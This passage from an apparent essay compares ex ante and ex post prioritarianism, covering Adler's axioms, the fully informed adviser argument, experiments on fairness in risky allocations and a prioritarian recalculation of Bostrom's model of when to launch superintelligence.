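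The proof works for any strictly concave *g*, because a prioritarian prefers two lives at 50, or even slightly below 50, to lives at 70 and 30. The conflict grows with the degree of priority. A prioritarian who accepts dominance must choose the equal option even if it lowers each person's expected well-being by up to 2.1 units with the square root, 4.2 with the logarithm, or 8 with γ = 2.

Utilitarians face no conflict here, because 70 and 30 add up to more than 49 and 49. Adler thinks the drawback of their view is that it ignores how well-being is distributed. Egalitarians face the same conflict as prioritarians. It arises for anyone who accepts the Pigou-Dalton principle that shifting well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the recipient doesn't end up above the giver.

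### Which axioms each rule satisfies

Adler also considers two axioms that make policies easier to assess. According to Decomposability, two policies are equally good if each person has the same chances of the same levels of well-being under both. According to Policy Separability, people whose prospects a choice doesn't affect have no bearing on which policy is better. The rules compare as follows:

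| Axiom | Utilitarian | Ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian | Expected EDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dominance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ex ante Pareto | Yes | Yes | No | Only when everyone shares the same fate |
| Decomposability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Policy Separability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Fleurbaey's expected EDE method has the same conflict over Lillian and Maya. The EDE of lives at 70 and 30 is 47.9, so the method also favours the equal option, even though the unequal one gives both people better prospects.

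### Axioms that lead to the ex post version

In *Ex-post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2023) proved that a ranking satisfies five axioms if and only if it is ex post prioritarian. Two of the axioms concern choices without risk. They are the Pigou-Dalton principle and the requirement that more well-being for one person and less for nobody is an improvement. The other three also cover risky choices. They are expected utility theory, a form of Policy Separability, and continuity, which means that small changes in well-being never change the ranking abruptly.

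The proof depends most on Policy Separability. Without risk, the axioms imply that we should rank outcomes by the sum of some function *g* of each person's well-being. Under expected utility theory, we then rank risky options by the expected value of a quantity that increases with this sum but needn't equal it. The quantity could be the logarithm of the sum, which gives catastrophe aversion, or the EDE. Policy Separability excludes both. If the quantity is a nonlinear function of the sum, the moral value of helping one person depends on how well off others are, including people whom the choice doesn't affect. Only a linear function avoids this, and it gives the ex post formula.

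Adler and colleagues defend Policy Separability by pointing out that the people who ever live include Cleopatra, Aristotle and countless others about whom we know nothing. If the well-being of unaffected people mattered to the choice of policy, we might need to know how well those lives went before choosing a policy today. They also mention colonists who leave for a distant star and lose all contact with Earth. It would be odd if the right decisions for the colonists depended on how people on Earth were faring.

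They also show that dominance cannot replace expected utility theory. Some rules satisfy dominance and the other four axioms but use weights in place of probabilities, so a 1% chance of disaster might count as 3%. Valuing a fall in risk from 2% to 1% the same as a fall from 52% to 51% therefore requires the stronger and more disputed axiom.

The five axioms also lead to Ord's counterexample. Two people will either have well-being levels of 36 and 49 for certain, or face a gamble with an equal chance that both have 4 or both have 100. The gamble raises each person's expected well-being to 52 and guarantees equality, but an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root rejects it, because its expected moral value is 12, compared with 13 for the certain option. The gamble has the higher expected EDE, at 52 compared with 42.25.

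Adler and the philosopher Nils Holtug replied that prioritarians attach no value to equality in itself, so this case should trouble them no more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie objects that a utilitarian could dismiss every complaint about unequal distributions in the same way. Alexandrie recommends the expected EDE to prioritarians who are troubled by the case, but proves that they must then give up Decomposability, which means they can no longer assess a policy by looking at each person's chances separately.

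### The fully informed adviser

Adler thinks that giving up dominance is much worse than giving up ex ante Pareto. He argues that when the results of policies are known, anyone who judges policies by their consequences must prefer the one with the better outcome. In Lillian and Maya's case, the policy maker knows that the equal option will have the better outcome and is unsure only about who would lose under the other option. Adler sees no reason why this uncertainty should change the choice, since it doesn't affect which option has the better outcome.

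He supports this with the maxim that a rational agent should do what they know a fully informed adviser with the same aims would recommend. A prioritarian adviser who knew how the coin would land would recommend the equal option, whether the result was heads or tails. The policy maker therefore knows what the advice would be, even without being able to consult the adviser.

The maxim comes from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* They imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them both one of two medicines. The first would leave each child with considerably impaired vision and well-being of 0.8. The second would leave one child with excellent vision and well-being of 1, and the other with severely impaired vision and well-being of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get the better outcome, so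 the second medicine gives both a higher expected well-being, 0.825.

If each child had a guardian who knew no more than Teresa, both guardians would ask for the second medicine. Fully informed guardians would disagree, because one would know that his child was going to be severely impaired. Teresa would side with that guardian, since she cares more about the child who would be worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine even though she doesn't know which child she is protecting.

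She might try to defend the second medicine by telling each child that it was the best choice for him given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that if she could learn the facts without giving anything up, she would have to do so, and could not defend her choice by saying she hadn't known them. They think ignorance is no better a justification when she can't learn the facts but can work out what she would choose if she knew them.

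With these numbers, the first medicine is better only if priority for the worse off is quite strong, as it is with γ = 2. A prioritarian who used the square root or the logarithm would choose the second medicine even after learning which child would lose.

A defender of ex ante Pareto can reply that the possible advisers agree about what to do but not about whom it is for. One would recommend the first medicine for Bill's sake, and the other would recommend it for Adam's. If Teresa has to justify her choice to each child separately, it matters that neither can complain about his prospects. But Teresa knows that one child will have the stronger claim, and an impartial person has no reason to wait to find out which child it is. The reply is convincing only to someone who thinks that what Teresa can say to each child now matters more than how their lives will go.

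Governments sometimes reason ex ante. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give the example of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which in 2009 recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49. It judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Routine screening would have helped some women with undiagnosed cancer who would otherwise be among the worst off, and an ex post prioritarian would have given the benefits to these women extra weight.

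As Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge, the maxim gives no guidance when only one person is affected or when everyone shares the same fate. If an AI system will either benefit everyone or kill everyone, an adviser who knew it was safe would recommend it, and one who knew it was deadly would not. A policy maker who doesn't know which is true can't infer what the adviser would say. So although the maxim counts against the ex ante version when a system is certain to kill a random tenth of humanity, it does not support the ex post prioritarian's extra caution about extinction, which depends on expected utility theory and Policy Separability together.

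### Adler's answer to ex ante Pareto

Almost everyone accepts that two outcomes are equally good if they are equally good for each person. In that case nobody has a stake in which one comes about, and it is hard to see how one could be better. Ex ante Pareto seems to apply the same idea to prospects.

Adler argues that the resemblance is misleading. Each person's expected well-being can be the same under two policies even when it is certain that some people will do better under the first and others under the second. The unequal option improves both Lillian's and Maya's prospects, but it is sure to leave one of them 19 units worse off than the equal option would. A prioritarian knows that this loss will outweigh the other person's gain, even without knowing who will lose.

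*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto axiom, as usually stated, is not completely defined, partly because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them. Under the unequal option, expected well-being is 50 for "Lillian" but 30 for "the person who loses the toss". The paper favours a supervaluationist reading, on which the axiom favours an option only if it is better for everyone under all such descriptions. The unequal option fails this test because it is worse for the loser of the toss. Prioritarians could then accept both dominance and ex ante Pareto in Lillian and Maya's case. The new reading wouldn't help ex post prioritarians when everyone shares the same fate, though, because every description of a person then gives the same expected well-being.

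Adler's own argument is also weakest when fates are shared, since no one will end up worse off than anyone else. He points out that even in these cases, ex ante Pareto can favour an option that is almost certain to be worse for everybody. For instance, it ranks a 1% chance that everyone has a wellbeing of 4,011 and a 99% chance that everyone has 10 above a guaranteed 50 for all. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root would also take this seemingly reckless gamble if the prize were a little over 155,000 instead of 4,011. Only a more concave function, such as one with γ = 2, rules out the gamble for every prize.

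### The adviser and the expected EDE

Adler also uses the fully informed adviser against the expected EDE. In his example, a policy maker must choose between two policies that affect Charles and Deb but not Ernie. There are two equally likely states of the world:

| Person | First policy, state 1 | First policy, state 2 | Second policy, state 1 | Second policy, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
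| Deb | 10 | 12 | 5 | 8 |

If Ernie will have 12 in state 1 and 100 in state 2, the first policy has the higher expected EDE, 15.53 to 15.51. If he will have 5 in state 1 and 6 in state 2, the second policy does, 5.27 to 5.26. An adviser who knew the state would rank the policies the same way in both cases, preferring the second policy in state 1 and the first in state 2. The policy maker therefore knows that the adviser would reject this combination of rankings. Adler regards this as decisive in favour of the ex post version.

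This argument seems less decisive than the one about dominance, because sensible people often have combinations of rankings that no informed adviser would share. Imagine a doctor with three pills. One will relieve a patient's illness, one will cure it and one will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell the last two apart. The doctor should rank the pill that gives relief above each of the others, although a fully informed adviser would certainly put the cure first. The doctor isn't irrational, because nobody can tell in advance which pill the adviser would recommend. The same is true of each choice about Charles and Deb taken separately. The better argument against the expected EDE is the original one, that decisions shouldn't depend on how well off unaffected people are.

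### Whether the ex post version differs from utilitarianism

An ex post prioritarian and a utilitarian who measured well-being by what the prioritarian calls *g*(*w*) would recommend the same policies, so McCarthy asks what the two disagree about. Alexandrie quotes his complaint that prioritarians lack a "convincing backstory" about why there is a precise enough measure of well-being.

McCarthy proposes to define the view by its attitude to risk instead. Suppose one option gives everyone a wellbeing of 50, and the other is a coin toss that leaves either everyone at 70 or everyone at 30. Before the toss, the two options are equally good for each person. On McCarthy's definition, a prioritarian is someone who thinks the certain option is better overall. This distinguishes the theory from utilitarianism, but it also makes its central claim hard to believe, because the coin toss is judged worse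 overall even though it is not a worse prospect for anyone.

Alexandrie replies that Parfit's original lecture was entirely about how well-being is distributed between people and did not mention risk, so it is more natural to define prioritarianism by the Pigou-Dalton principle. Adler and Holtug add that whether the principle is plausible is a separate question from whether it distinguishes the two theories.

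These replies settle the definition but not the worry about measurement. Adler answers that worry by measuring well-being partly through comparisons of differences that don't involve gambles, such as whether moving from one life to a second is a greater gain than moving from a third to a fourth. He then assumes the resulting scale agrees with the one von Neumann and Morgenstern's method would produce, an assumption named after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli.

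If people can make such comparisons, the ex post version is a real alternative to utilitarianism. But the Bernoulli assumption implies that a prospect's value to a person equals their expected well-being, so ex post prioritarians can't avoid conflict with ex ante Pareto by choosing a *g* that matches people's own caution about risk.

### Choices made in stages

In a single choice, ex ante prioritarians never pick an option when another would give everyone better prospects, but this does not hold over a series of choices. Alexandrie credits Gustafsson with proving that ex ante prioritarianism violates a version of ex ante Pareto for plans.

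Lillian and Maya's example shows how this happens. Suppose a policy maker chooses after the coin lands between a well-being of 49 for both people and a well-being of 70 for the winner and 30 for the loser. No uncertainty remains, so an ex ante prioritarian who uses the square root chooses 49 for both, whichever way the coin landed. Before the toss, this plan gives each person an expected well-being of 49, while a plan to always choose the unequal option would give each of them 50.

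An ex post prioritarian would follow the same plan, but would also have chosen the equal option before the toss. The ex ante prioritarian prefers the unequal option before the toss but rejects it afterwards. They would accept a loss of almost one unit per person to be able to bind themselves in advance. The main argument for the ex ante version is that it respects everyone's prospects, and this argument is much weaker if ex ante prioritarians can end up with a plan that is worse for everyone.

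They could avoid the problem by being resolute, which means choosing the plan with the best prospects at the start and sticking to it. But it is unclear which moment counts as the start. The first point in a decision diagram depends on how someone drew it. Starting from each policy maker's first choice doesn't help if one policy maker decides after heads and another after tails, because both begin after the toss and choose 49. Going back to the beginning of history would work in principle, but people who did not yet exist may have had no prospects then.

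Resolute choice also abandons the worse off when no uncertainty remains. After the coin lands heads, a resolute policy maker knows that Maya will live at 30 and could raise her to 49, but refuses because she could have won the toss. Yet this is the kind of choice that made priority attractive in Nagel's example of the two children.

Looking back seems right in one kind of case. An ex ante prioritarian who has a single treatment for two people prefers to toss a coin for it, because this evens out their prospects. Once the coin has landed, their prospects are uneven again, so another toss seems to be needed, and so on without end. Fleurbaey mentions a reply by the economists Epstein and Segal, who let decisions depend on the past: if the two people have already had a fair toss, there is no need for another. This is reasonable when a new toss could only replace one winner with another, but less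 so when, as with Maya, the policy maker could still improve the worse outcome.

### Testing an AI system before using it

Governments make AI policy in stages, as tests and incidents reveal more about the systems. An ex ante prioritarian may then have a reason to avoid evidence. Imagine an AI system that will leave half the population at 70 and the other half at 30. Without the system, everyone will be at 49. Which half loses depends on which kinds of work the system replaces. Nobody knows this at first, but a free test would show it.

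Without the test, everyone's expected well-being with the system is 50, and an ex ante prioritarian approves it. After the test, they would cancel it. Since they can foresee this, they would rather approve the system before anyone runs the test. An ex post prioritarian would reject the system either way, so they have no reason to avoid the test. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve mention the standard principle of decision theory that someone who reasons correctly never does worse by getting more information if the available options stay the same. Ex post prioritarians can accept this principle but ex ante prioritarians can't, which is a serious practical drawback in a field where safety depends on finding out who could be harmed.

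Evidence about a shared catastrophe doesn't cause this difficulty. Take the earlier system that would raise everyone from 75 to 81 if it is safe and leave them at 25 if it is not, with a 10% risk. An ex ante prioritarian would permit it today and an ex post prioritarian who uses the square root would not. Now suppose a test has a 75% chance of lowering the estimated risk to 4% and a 25% chance of raising it to 28%. Both would run the test, permit the system at 4% and refuse it at 28%. They disagree only about what to do if no test is possible:

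| Option | Equivalent certain life, ex ante | Equivalent certain life, ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | 75.4 | 74.0 |
| Forgo | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Test first | 77.8 | 77.4 |

### Whose probabilities define a prospect

So far we have assumed that the policy maker knows the probabilities. When people disagree about them, we have to decide whose beliefs to use in calculating a person's expected well-being.

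Using each person's own beliefs can lead to bad choices. Suppose one option puts either Lillian or Maya at 70 and the other at 30, while the alternative puts both at 55. Each is 80% confident of being the one at 70, so each expects 62 from the unequal option and prefers it. But they can't both be right, and on any probabilities they could share, their expected levels add up to 100, compared with 110 under the alternative. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because people support the same option for reasons that contradict each other. Two countries that both welcome a race to build powerful AI, each confident of winning it, could be in this position.

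Not all agreement between people with different beliefs is spurious. One expert might support a safety rule because she fears that AI systems will escape human control, and another because he fears that criminals will misuse them. If the rule protects against both dangers, it will still look worthwhile after they discuss their reasons. A policy maker can check whether their agreement is spurious by asking whether the rule would be better on a single set of probabilities that both experts find reasonable.

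An obvious way to get a single set of probabilities is to average the experts' estimates. For an ex post prioritarian, if one policy is better than another on each expert's estimates, it is also better on the average, because expected moral value is linear in the probabilities.

Averaging experts' probabilities can reverse an ex ante prioritarian's verdict. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that the unequal option will favour Lillian and another is 90% sure that it will favour Maya. On either estimate, one person's expected well-being is 66 and the other's is 34. With the square root, this gives an ex ante value of 13.95, which is less than the equal option's 14, so both experts recommend the equal option. Averaging their estimates gives each person a 50% chance of being favoured and an expected well-being of 50. The value is then 14.14, so an ex ante prioritarian chooses the unequal option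 against the advice of both experts. This is the same violation of dominance as before, with two experts in place of two states of the world.

Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe can matter more than the choice between the versions. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Ex ante and ex post prioritarians who used the square root would both permit the system that would raise everyone from 75 to 81 if the risk were 5%, and both would reject it if the risk were 16.2%. They would disagree only if the risk were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

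Sometimes the evidence is too thin to support any single probability, which is called severe uncertainty. Policy makers might then consider a range of probabilities and give extra weight to the pessimistic end. If Lillian's chance of winning could be anything from 10% to 90%, her expected well-being under the unequal option is between 34 and 66, and so is Maya's. A cautious ex ante prioritarian who used the lowest figure for each of them would prefer an option that gives both 35, even though the unequal option is certain to produce a total of 100 instead of 70. But the two low figures can't both be correct, because Maya wins whenever Lillian loses. An ex post prioritarian avoids this mistake because the outcome will contain one life at 70 and one at 30 whatever the probabilities are.

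Uncertainty about a shared catastrophe doesn't cancel out in this way. If the risk that an AI system will kill everyone is between 1% and 20%, expected well-being with the system is between 69.8 and 80.4, and the low figure could be correct for everyone at once. Under either version, a policy maker who gave enough weight to the pessimistic estimate would choose a guaranteed well-being of 75 over the system.

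## Experiments on how people weigh chances and outcomes for others

Many of the arguments so far depend on philosophers' judgements about imaginary cases. Economists have put similar choices to larger groups, mostly students and often with real money at stake. Their experiments can show which principles people use, how consistently they use them, and whether they share the philosophers' judgements, but not which principle is right.

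### Sharing the chances of a prize

In the dictator game, a standard economic experiment, one person divides a sum of money between themselves and a stranger who has no say. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, added risk to this game. They recruited 152 undergraduates at the University of Maryland and made half of them dictators. Each dictator completed six tasks, dividing 100 tokens in each, and the experimenters paid out one task chosen at random.

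In the standard game, a token was worth ten cents to whoever received it. In four other tasks, some or all of the tokens were chances to win a prize, but each was still worth ten cents on average. The results were:

| What the tokens gave | Average number given away | Dictators who gave any |
|---|---|---|
| Money for both players | 21.1 | 50% |
| Money for the dictator, chances of $10 for the stranger | 15.6 | 51% |
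| Money for the dictator, chances of $5 for the stranger | 15.4 | 61% |
| Chances of one $10 prize that only one player could win | 18.2 | 43% |
| Chances of $10 for each player, in separate draws | 16.3 | 46% |

A purely ex post view has the most trouble explaining what dictators did when there was a single prize. One player got $10 and the other got nothing, however the dictator divided the chances. Dictators who cared only about final results, and even slightly preferred to win themselves, would have kept every token. But 43% gave some away, so many dictators probably cared about the stranger's chance of winning, though some may simply have liked giving.

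A purely ex ante view fits the results better, but not perfectly. Someone who compared only expected payments would give the same number of tokens in all five tasks, but dictators gave about a quarter fewer when only the stranger's payment was risky. Brock and colleagues conclude that people may combine ex ante and ex post concerns, as Parfit's hybrid view does.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016) dispute the evidence against the ex ante view, arguing that results from the most relevant tasks do not differ significantly, that the analysis assumes people are neutral about risk, and that the tasks differ in what they disclose. Freundt and Lange (2017) warn that risk aversion may strongly affect giving. A dictator might give less because an uncertain $10 is worth less to the stranger than its average value, which is still a judgement about the stranger's prospects. Lotteries also make it easier to hide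 selfishness, because a stranger who wins nothing can't tell how many tokens the dictator gave. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a purely ex post view than against a purely ex ante one.

The study also provides a limited test of whether giving depends on how the two players' outcomes are linked. With the single prize, one player wins and the other loses, whereas separate draws can leave both with $10 or both with nothing. Giving did not differ significantly between these tasks, but 76 dictators, many of whom gave nothing, are too few to rule out a modest effect. The study also had no task in which both players always won or lost together.

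In the sixth task, dictators could change how risky each player's payment was but not its average. About 22% gave both players the same risk, and those who had been more generous in the standard game tended to come closer to this. Brock and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, in which dictators tended to be more cautious when a risk affected another person as well as themselves. This gives some support to Parfit's idea that we should be careful on other people's behalf, although the dictators may also have wanted to avoid blame.

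### Fairness before and after the draw

In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked people to decide between two poor families in Kenya, to remove the dictator's self-interest. They ran several versions of the experiment, with 702 subjects in total, at the University of California, San Diego. In each version, 20 lottery tickets gave the families a chance of a $10 donation. A computer had already divided ten, and the subject divided the other ten.

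If the computer gave eight tickets to one family and two to the other, a subject could equalize the families' chances by giving two of the remaining ten tickets to the first family and eight to the second. Subjects equalized the chances in about two-thirds of their choices. If the winning ticket was among the subject's ten, the experimenters said so, without revealing which ticket it was, and unexpectedly let the subject revise the division.

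One group of 71 people revised 68% of these choices, usually to give five of their own tickets to each family. Across four groups totalling 239 people, subjects most often equalised the families' overall chances before the draw and split their own tickets evenly after it (44% of cases). In another 17%, they equalised the overall chances and kept to that division. Practice did not make people more consistent.

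Andreoni and colleagues call the later division "ex post fair", but it does not reflect ex post prioritarianism. One family will get the whole prize and the other will get nothing, so an ex post prioritarian who considers the families equally deserving is indifferent between all divisions, both before and after the news. The subjects who switched acted more like ex ante prioritarians who reassess each family's prospects whenever they learn something new.

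Switching undoes the equality that subjects first created. If they always split their own tickets evenly after learning that one of those tickets has won, the family the computer favoured has a 65% chance of the prize from the start. An ex ante prioritarian who foresaw this would want to commit in advance, for the same reason as in the choice about Lillian and Maya.

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people want to give up the chance to revise their decisions. They had 72 subjects make four decisions with possible revisions, then let them choose whether to give up later revisions. Subjects chose to give them up 41% of the time and to keep them 30% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. But the subjects most inclined to give them up had never revised, and may just have wanted to avoid answering twice. Those who had switched from equal overall chances to an even split at both opportunities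 chose to keep later revisions more than half the time and to give them up only 17% of the time.

Another 46 people wrote instructions, before the draw, for what to do if one of their tickets won. An even split of their own tickets was the choice in 57% of these instructions, and only 16% kept the overall chances equal. The most common answers match neither version of prioritarianism throughout:

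| Decision | Ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | Equal overall chances | Indifferent | Equal overall chances |
| After learning that one of their own tickets won | Even split of their own tickets | Indifferent | Even split of their own tickets |
| Instructions written before the draw | Equal overall chances | Indifferent | Even split of their own tickets |

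Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is to apply a simple rule of equal treatment to each decision separately. They leave open whether people with this attitude overlook the effect of the whole plan or knowingly ignore it. Consistent with this, several subjects wrote that they had revised their choice for the same reason they first made it, and none mentioned any tension between the two choices.

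An ex post prioritarian does have a definite preference when the prize can be divided. In another version, a coin toss decided whether the computer's division of a sum of money or the subject's took effect. Suppose the computer gives everything to one family. An ex ante prioritarian would give everything to the other family to even out their prospects, while an ex post prioritarian would choose an equal split. Andreoni and colleagues found a similar switch, from compensating for the computer's division before the toss to sharing more equally afterwards.

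This makes it harder to cite popular intuitions in support of ex ante prioritarianism, because many people who want equal chances are willing to abandon them when they learn more. Voters might likewise accept an AI system because everyone seems equally likely to benefit, then demand protection for the people it harms once they know who those people are. Andreoni and colleagues see a similar tension in health insurance, where people who could have bought fairly priced cover while healthy may later seem to deserve affordable cover when they are ill.

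### Small prizes and whole lives

In these experiments, subjects cared much more about equal chances than either kind of prioritarian would. Andreoni and colleagues offered 72 subjects an increase in the prize if all ten of their tickets went to the family to which they had given fewer. Subjects refused an extra 10 cents in 75% of cases and an extra $5, a 50% increase, in 47%.

An ex post prioritarian would take any bonus, because one family will win and the other will get nothing either way, and the bonus gives the winner more money. An ex ante prioritarian would give up part of the prize to keep the chances equal, but only a tiny part. Suppose each family is treated as one person, and winning $10 raises that person's lifetime well-being from 25 to 25.1. With the square root as *g*, having equal chances instead of 90% and 10% is worth about a third of a cent. With γ = 2, it is worth about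 1.3 cents.

People who refuse $5 therefore seem to value a fair lottery for its own sake, or to consider the prize separately from the rest of the families' lives. A $10 prize barely changes how well anyone's life goes as a whole, so the experiments are evidence about people's views on fairness in dividing small prizes, but not about how much priority they would give to someone who might die at 25 instead of 81.

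### Health within one life and between lives

Health economists have studied much larger losses, though usually with hypothetical questions. They often ask people what risk of death they would accept, or how many years of life they would give up, to be cured of a condition. They use the answers to score each condition on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). The questions involve trade-offs within one person's life, but health planners use the scores to choose between patients.

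*Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996) describes a test of whether people accept this use of their answers. Economics students first scored three conditions, using either a rating scale or one of the two methods above. In a second survey, they chose which patients to treat, including in a comparison with acutely fatal appendicitis. The researchers adapted these questions to each student's scores, so a student who thought the scores measured social value would have been indifferent between the options.

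The students strongly favoured the more severely ill. Their choices implied that treating these patients was between ten and 100,000 times as valuable as their scores predicted. If someone gives a condition a score of 0.9, for example, curing ten people of it should be as good as saving one life. With a tenfold gap, it would take 100 cures to equal one life saved, and with a 100,000-fold gap it would take a million.

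Ordinary degrees of priority can't explain such large gaps. Suppose all the patients are 25 and would live to 81, and each later year with the condition counts for nine-tenths of a healthy one. The number of cures that would be as good as saving one life is:

| Degree of priority | Cures equal to one life saved |
|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 10 |
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 12.6 |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 16.4 |
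| γ = 2 | 30.2 |

To reach 100 cures, γ would have to be about 3.6, and to reach a million it would have to be about 13. But the students' answers were also inconsistent. They valued some treatments ten times as much as others in one scenario and a hundred times as much in another. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that people give priority to the severely ill, but we can't use it to determine how large γ should be.

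Nord, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (1999), in *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes*, propose a way to include this priority in health planning. They distinguish the benefit of treatment to a patient from its value to society and add weights for the severity of the illness and for the patient's potential for health. They also suggest that a year of life gained by a chronically ill or disabled person should count as a full year if that person considers it better than being dead.

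Otsuka and Voorhoeve base their one-person argument partly on findings like these, which they contrast with people's choices about their own treatment. In *Empirical and Armchair Ethics* (2012), Bognar questions whether the findings support the argument.

One difficulty is that the health scores depend on who gives them. Bognar notes that patients who have adapted to a chronic condition tend to consider it less bad than people without it do. The scores also depend on an assumption about people's attitudes to risk. Researchers also disagree about what people express when they choose between groups of patients. Nord thinks these choices partly reflect views about fairness, but the World Bank and the World Health Organization have used them to measure how bad a condition is for the person who has it.

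Part of what looks like a concern for fairness between people may already be present in how people value their own health. Nord, Enge and Gundersen (2010), in *QALYs*, suggest that patients may value a moderate improvement almost as much as a large one, because they compare it with their present health and because further gains add less and less value.

Bognar cites evidence from Colin Green that people care about the worse off in general and not only about severe illness. Green found an even stronger preference for the worse-off group when the survey called its members "disadvantaged" instead of describing their health.

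The comparison also leaves out choices made for a single stranger, which matter most to the dispute. An ex post prioritarian can accept that people seek the highest expected well-being for themselves and still think a stranger should choose more cautiously for them. To test Otsuka and Voorhoeve's claim, researchers would need to ask the same people to choose for one stranger with two possible futures, and then for two strangers who would each have one of those futures. Comparing what people want for themselves with how they would ration care changes both the number of people affected and whether the chooser is one of them.

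### Many deaths in one event

Adler and colleagues cite surveys by Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), Covey and colleagues (2010) and Rheinberger (2010) as evidence against a higher value per life for catastrophic risks.

These findings fit both standard versions of prioritarianism and count against adding a formal aversion to catastrophes. They provide less evidence about Fleurbaey's expected EDE, which can give each death less weight when more people die, because someone can oppose giving each death more weight in such cases without wanting to give it less.

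The public's greater alarm about disasters may not conflict with these findings. A large accident can lead people to believe a technology is more dangerous than they thought, so they may want stricter rules afterwards without thinking that its victims mattered more than the victims of car crashes.

A small probability of human extinction is much harder to judge. The San Diego subjects chose for distant families and had nothing to lose themselves, whereas people asked about an AI catastrophe would be judging a risk to themselves and everyone they know. The economics students' valuations differed tenfold between scenarios even when they were comparing familiar medical treatments. Researchers asking people how much to sacrifice for a 0.1% cut in extinction risk would therefore need to word the question in several ways before anyone used the answers to choose a priority function.

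## Economic models of AI risk, recalculated under both versions

Several economists and philosophers have modelled how much AI risk is worth taking and how much society should spend to reduce it. The best-known models leave out priority for the worse off, usually by assuming that everyone is alike or by adding up expected well-being. But their published numbers are often enough to calculate what each version of prioritarianism would imply.

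### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch an AI system far more capable than humans. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will soon die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from causes that such a system might learn to cure, including ageing.

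The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. It leaves out the loss of future generations, which would count heavily against risking extinction.

The simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives them about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when:

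(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom doesn't calculate these limits for prioritarians, but we can do so with a few assumptions. Suppose everyone is 33 years old and well-being is proportional to years lived. A person's lifetime total is then 33 if the launch kills everyone now, 73 if nobody ever launches the system, and 1,433 if the launch succeeds. An ex post prioritarian launches if (1 − *x*)·*g*(1,433) + *x*·*g*(33) is greater than *g*(73). The highest acceptable risks are:

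| Degree of priority | 1,400 more years, ex ante | 1,400 more years, ex post | 60 more years, ex ante | 60 more years, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 97% | 97% | 33% | 33% |
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 97% | 91% | 33% | 28% |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 97% | 79% | 33% | 23% |
| γ = 2 | 97% | 44% | 33% | 15% |

As with the earlier gambles that everyone shares, an ex ante prioritarian agrees with a utilitarian. An ex post prioritarian gives each year after age 73 less weight than each of the 40 years before it. With the logarithm, and compared with dying at 33, the moral gain from living to 73 is 21% of the gain from living to 1,433, so a launch needs at least a 21% chance of success.

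These figures treat lifespans of 73 and 1,433 years as certain, although in Bostrom's model people die at random ages. Allowing for random ages of death changes the ex post limits for 1,400 more years by less than one percentage point with the square root and the logarithm. With γ = 2, it raises the limit from 44% to 52%, because some people will die soon even without the launch, and strong priority gives their deaths a lot of weight too.

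The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome of a failed launch. If failure instead left people alive in misery, with a lifetime total of 5 rather than 33, the ex ante limit would fall only from 97% to 95%. The ex post limit would fall from 91% to 82% with the square root, and from 79% to 53% with the logarithm.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Bostrom's later models allow for delay. Safety research makes the system less dangerous each year, but people keep dying of other causes while they wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that we should wait until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to:

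**Risk at the best launch date** = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6%. An initial risk of 50% falls to that level in 9.4 years. If the initial risk is below 18.6%, it is best to launch immediately.

With a population of identical 33-year-olds, an ex ante prioritarian would again choose the same date as a utilitarian. An ex post prioritarian would wait only slightly longer, for a total of 9.5 years with the square root, 9.9 with the logarithm and 11.0 with γ = 2. The difference is small because waiting causes early deaths too. Someone who dies of cancer at 36 during the delay ends up as badly off as someone killed at 36 by an AI system, so an ex post prioritarian gives both deaths the same weight.

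The best launch date is usually later if people care less about years in the distant future, and earlier if quality of life after the launch is higher, though the effect of quality of life levels off. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished system, so he tends to favour reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment.

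### Counting caution twice

Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so Bostrom includes a model in which each extra year is worth less to a person than the one before. In the main version, the value of a span of life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. This makes the best delay somewhat longer but doesn't change the overall pattern of results.

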